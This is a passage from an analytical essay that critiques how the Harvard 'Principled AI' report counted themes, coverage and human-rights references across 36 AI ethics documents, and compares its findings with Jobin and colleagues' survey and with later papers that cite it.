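A document whose only Privacy principle is a recommendation for data protection laws counts as much toward the 97 percent as one with all eight Privacy principles. This rule favors themes with more principles, because a document has ten ways to qualify for Accountability and only three for Promotion of Human Values.

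The benchmark column gives an idea of how much this could matter. It is a calculation, not a figure from Fjeld and colleagues. The average document contains about 17 of the 47 principles, or 36 percent. Suppose every principle had a 36 percent chance of appearing in any document, whatever else the document contained. A theme with n principles would then appear in this share of documents:

1 − (1 − 0.36)ⁿ

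That comes to 74 percent for a theme with three principles and 99 percent for one with ten. Six of the eight real figures are within five percentage points of the benchmark.

The benchmark's assumption is false, because some principles are much more common than others and some tend to appear together. But the benchmark shows that a ranking much like the published one could arise even if issuers had no preference among the themes. The figures of 97 and 69 percent therefore do not show that issuers cared more about accountability than about human values. The length of a theme's list of principles is a poorer explanation for the results of Fairness, which is somewhat above the benchmark, and Professional Responsibility, which is clearly below it.

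Covering a wider range of subject matter can raise a theme's prevalence. Splitting "fairness" into two narrower principles would not change its theme's prevalence, because the same documents would qualify. Moving environmental responsibility into Promotion of Human Values could raise that theme's prevalence but not lower it.

### How much of a theme the documents contain

The size of the wheel's dots shows theme coverage, which gives a different impression. The report lists the frequency of each principle, and the sum of these frequencies is the average number of principles per document. For example, if half the documents contain one principle and a quarter contain another, the documents contain an average of 0.75 of the two principles.

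Adding the frequencies of the eight Privacy principles gives an average of about 2.2 principles per document, or 27 percent of the eight. For the three Promotion of Human Values principles, the average is about 1.4, or 46 percent. These averages, like the 17 out of 47 above, are calculated from the report's rounded percentages. Rounding could change the Privacy average by no more than 0.04.

Nearly every document addresses privacy, but the average document contains only about a quarter of the principles under that theme. Eleven documents have nothing under Promotion of Human Values, but the rest contain two of its three principles on average.

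Coverage depends on how finely the list divides a subject, so it doesn't measure commitment either. The Privacy list includes narrow legal rights, such as rectification and erasure, that a one-page company statement is unlikely to mention. Merging those two rights into one item would probably have raised Privacy's coverage, even with the same documents.

The percentage of documents that include a theme shows how widely issuers shared a concern. Readers who want to know what the issuers asked for need the percentages for the separate principles within the theme, which can be very different. For example, 97 percent of the documents include the privacy theme, but only 6 percent include the right to erasure.

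### References to human rights

The team also recorded whether each document referred to human rights, and 23 of the 36 did. Five of these used human rights as the framework for the whole document, and the other 18 only mentioned them.

Seven of the eight company documents refer to human rights, compared with six of the 13 government documents. This surprised Fjeld and colleagues, who had expected governments to refer to human rights more often than companies. Two of the three intergovernmental documents also do so, as do eight of the 12 from civil society and multistakeholder groups. Fjeld and colleagues caution that they did not design the sample to be complete or representative.

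The gap between companies and governments is large, but the groups are small. If those 13 references were distributed at random among the 21 documents, companies would get seven or more about 7 percent of the time. Since the team picked the documents, even a gap too large to attribute to chance might only reflect which companies it picked. A mention also requires very little of an issuer. Google's 2018 principles mention human rights in one clause of the list of applications the company would not pursue.

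The total also rose by at least eight after the June 2019 draft, and the four added documents can account for at most half of the increase.

The rest could have innocent explanations. The team had asked the public for comments, and issuers may have pointed out passages that the coders had missed. The team may also have replaced drafts with final versions, or changed its mind about what counts as a reference, since recording "whether and how" documents referred to human rights left room for borderline cases. Without the list of 32 documents and their original marks, nobody outside the team can tell which of these happened. Four documents account for 11 percentage points in the final corpus, so decisions like these can affect the percentages as much as real differences between issuers.

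### Counting one text twice

The identical OECD and G20 principles share a spoke on the wheel but count as two documents in the percentages. Counting them once would barely change the percentages for the whole corpus. The human rights figure, for example, would fall from 64 percent (23 of 36) to 63 percent (22 of 35).

Counting the shared text twice matters more for small groups and rare principles. If it were counted once, the intergovernmental figure would fall from two of three to one of two. A principle that appeared only in the shared text has a frequency of 6 percent under the double count, about twice what it would have under a single count.

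The intergovernmental figure is also odd because it seems to conflict with a footnote in the report. If the OECD and G20 documents are the two that refer to human rights, then the third, the Council of Europe's charter on AI in courts, does not, yet the footnote cites the charter on human rights. The coders may have wanted the words "human rights", while the charter's first principle is respect for "fundamental rights", a common European term. Or the footnote may refer to the charter's commentary, which the team did not code. There may also have been a mistake.

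The right to erasure has a similar mismatch. Its frequency of 6 percent means two documents, but the report discusses four under that heading. The most likely reason is the coding rule about explicit rights, since Fjeld and colleagues could have discussed a document that favors deleting data without counting it. If so, tallying the documents discussed under each principle would give some wrong frequencies.

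### Did newer documents cover more themes?

Fjeld and colleagues observe that the documents touching all eight themes tended to be more recent, but they give no statistic to support this, such as a count of those documents by year.

At most 25 of the 36 documents can address all eight themes, because the published percentages show that 11 have nothing on human control and 11 have nothing on human values. The average document addresses 6.9 themes. In the draft, Hilligoss wrote that "many" documents addressed all eight and that the rest addressed at least a few.

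Only six of the 36 documents date from before 2018, so comparisons between early and late documents are unreliable. Suppose two of those six touched on all eight themes, and 18 of the 30 later ones did. The share would rise from 33 to 60 percent, but randomly shuffling the dates among the documents would produce a rise at least that large more than a fifth of the time.

Fjeld and colleagues expected references to human rights to increase over time, but reported that their dataset was too small and covered too short a period to show such a trend. For the same reasons, it can't show a trend in themes.

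A real increase could also have several causes. Later issuers may have agreed with earlier ones, or copied them to avoid looking incomplete. Their documents may also have been longer, and longer documents are more likely to touch every theme. If the team coded the oldest documents first, those documents shaped the list and should fit it best, which would work against an increase. A clear rise despite this would be more convincing, but showing it would take the document-level marks, which the team has not published.

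### Whether other surveys confirm the themes

Jobin and colleagues' results are the most useful comparison because they searched more widely and settled their categories at the end of their analysis. The table matches five Harvard themes with their nearest equivalents in the Jobin study.

| Harvard theme | Share of 36 | Nearest category in Jobin and colleagues | Share of 84 |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Transparency and Explainability | 94% | Transparency | 87% |
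| Fairness and Non-discrimination | 100% | Justice and fairness | 81% |
| Accountability | 97% | Responsibility | 71% |
| Safety and Security | 81% | Non-maleficence | 71% |
| Privacy | 97% | Privacy | 56% |

All five appear in a majority of documents in both surveys, but the surveys define the categories differently. The Harvard team put consent under Privacy, while Jobin and colleagues put it under freedom and autonomy, so a document that only asked for people's consent would count toward privacy in the Harvard survey but not in the other. The Harvard team also put remedies and the ability to challenge a decision under Accountability, while Jobin and colleagues put them under justice and fairness.

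That may explain part of the 41-point gap on privacy, and so may the choice of documents. Nineteen documents appear in both surveys, and the Harvard team gave 18 of them a Privacy mark. If Jobin and colleagues had marked the same 18, they would have found privacy in only 29 of their other 65 documents, or 45 percent. Comparing the two teams' marks on the shared documents would help separate the two explanations.

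*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten surveys, including these two. It starts from an earlier review of surveys, drops one study and adds another. It finds that the most frequent principles cover all seven requirements that the European Commission's expert group set for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, wellbeing and accountability.

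Several of the ten surveys did not start afresh with different documents, so together they are weaker evidence than ten independent surveys would be. Both the Harvard corpus and the collection that Jobin and colleagues analyzed include the expert group's own guidelines. The group's requirements therefore appear in those two surveys partly because the surveys covered the text that contains them.

Some of the surveys also chose their categories in advance. Papademas and colleagues report that Attard-Frost, Ríos and Walters checked 47 guidelines for fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. The comparison counts all four as principles on which guidelines converge, but a survey limited to four principles can only show how common they are, not that they are the main ones.

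Another of the ten, by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, reviewed 93 research articles about auditing AI and sorted their terms into eight principles. It then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity, although none of the articles explicitly mentioned them. The resulting 11 principles are exactly the categories of Jobin and colleagues, so the later review almost certainly borrowed them. Its agreement with the earlier review is therefore little evidence of which categories the articles would have produced without that list.

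Papademas and colleagues also call the Harvard report a systematic literature review, but the report used purposive sampling. A reader who trusted the label might assume that the 36 documents were everything a search had found.

Some years earlier, Ravit Dotan had doubted that such a comparison could settle the matter. In an article in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2022), Dotan compared five surveys and noted that each had a different set of themes. Dotan argued that combining surveys would probably not produce a unique set either, because the result would depend on which surveys were included and how they were combined. Even if it did, most of the documents came from North America and Europe, so Dotan argued that adopting their common core everywhere could impose the preferences of a small elite on everyone else.

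Both of Dotan's points seem right to me, but the overlap between surveys still has some value as evidence. The Harvard team and Jobin and colleagues built their categories separately, and 17 of the Harvard documents were not in the other collection. Both teams found fairness, transparency and accountability in most documents, which is decent evidence that these concerns were widespread. The overlap is much weaker evidence that there are eight themes rather than five or 11.

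### How later writers use the result

Researchers still cite the Harvard report as evidence of consensus. In July 2026, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues cited it and Jobin and colleagues in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* for a "notable convergence" around a core set of principles. They listed six groups of values as appearing in most guidelines and took this as broad agreement on how AI systems should behave.

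One of the six groups is "humanity/beneficence/sustainability". In the survey by Jobin and colleagues, beneficence appeared in 41 of the 84 documents and sustainability in 14, so neither appeared in a majority on its own. The group as a whole may well do so, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that most guidelines called for sustainable AI.

In the same paper, Papademas and colleagues examined 938 tools for trustworthy AI in an OECD catalogue, which lists transparency and explainability separately. Transparency was the most common objective, while far fewer tools dealt with explainability. The Harvard report gives a single figure of 94 percent for the two together, which would hide any such difference among its documents.

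*From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) is more critical of AI principles as a whole. Yilma compares them with "Internet bills of rights", declarations of digital rights that campaigners and some governments have issued over the past two decades. Many appeared after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, but interest faded, partly because no institution kept the work going. Yilma thinks interest in AI principles could fade too. Their issuers rarely respond to one another, and without an accepted set of principles, companies can define fairness to suit themselves. Yilma wants an institutional process to clarify the principles and bring in more countries, and suggests that UNESCO and the OECD could help lead it.

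Some of Yilma's factual claims don't match the Harvard corpus. Yilma writes that none of the surveys found guidelines from Latin America, but the corpus includes documents from Argentina and Chile. Yilma also calls references to human rights uncommon, with the Toronto Declaration as an exception, but the Harvard team found them in 23 of the 36 documents. Yilma's point is more accurate for documents that use human rights law as their framework, since only five of the 36 did.

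Fjeld and colleagues had already conceded part of the main criticism when they called principles only a starting place for governance, and Yilma borrows their description of a "fractured global conversation". But their caveats don't address the complaint that issuers ignore one another. The G20's adoption of the OECD text shows that some issuers did draw on others' work. Finding out how many did would require tracing who cited or copied whom, which the team did not record.
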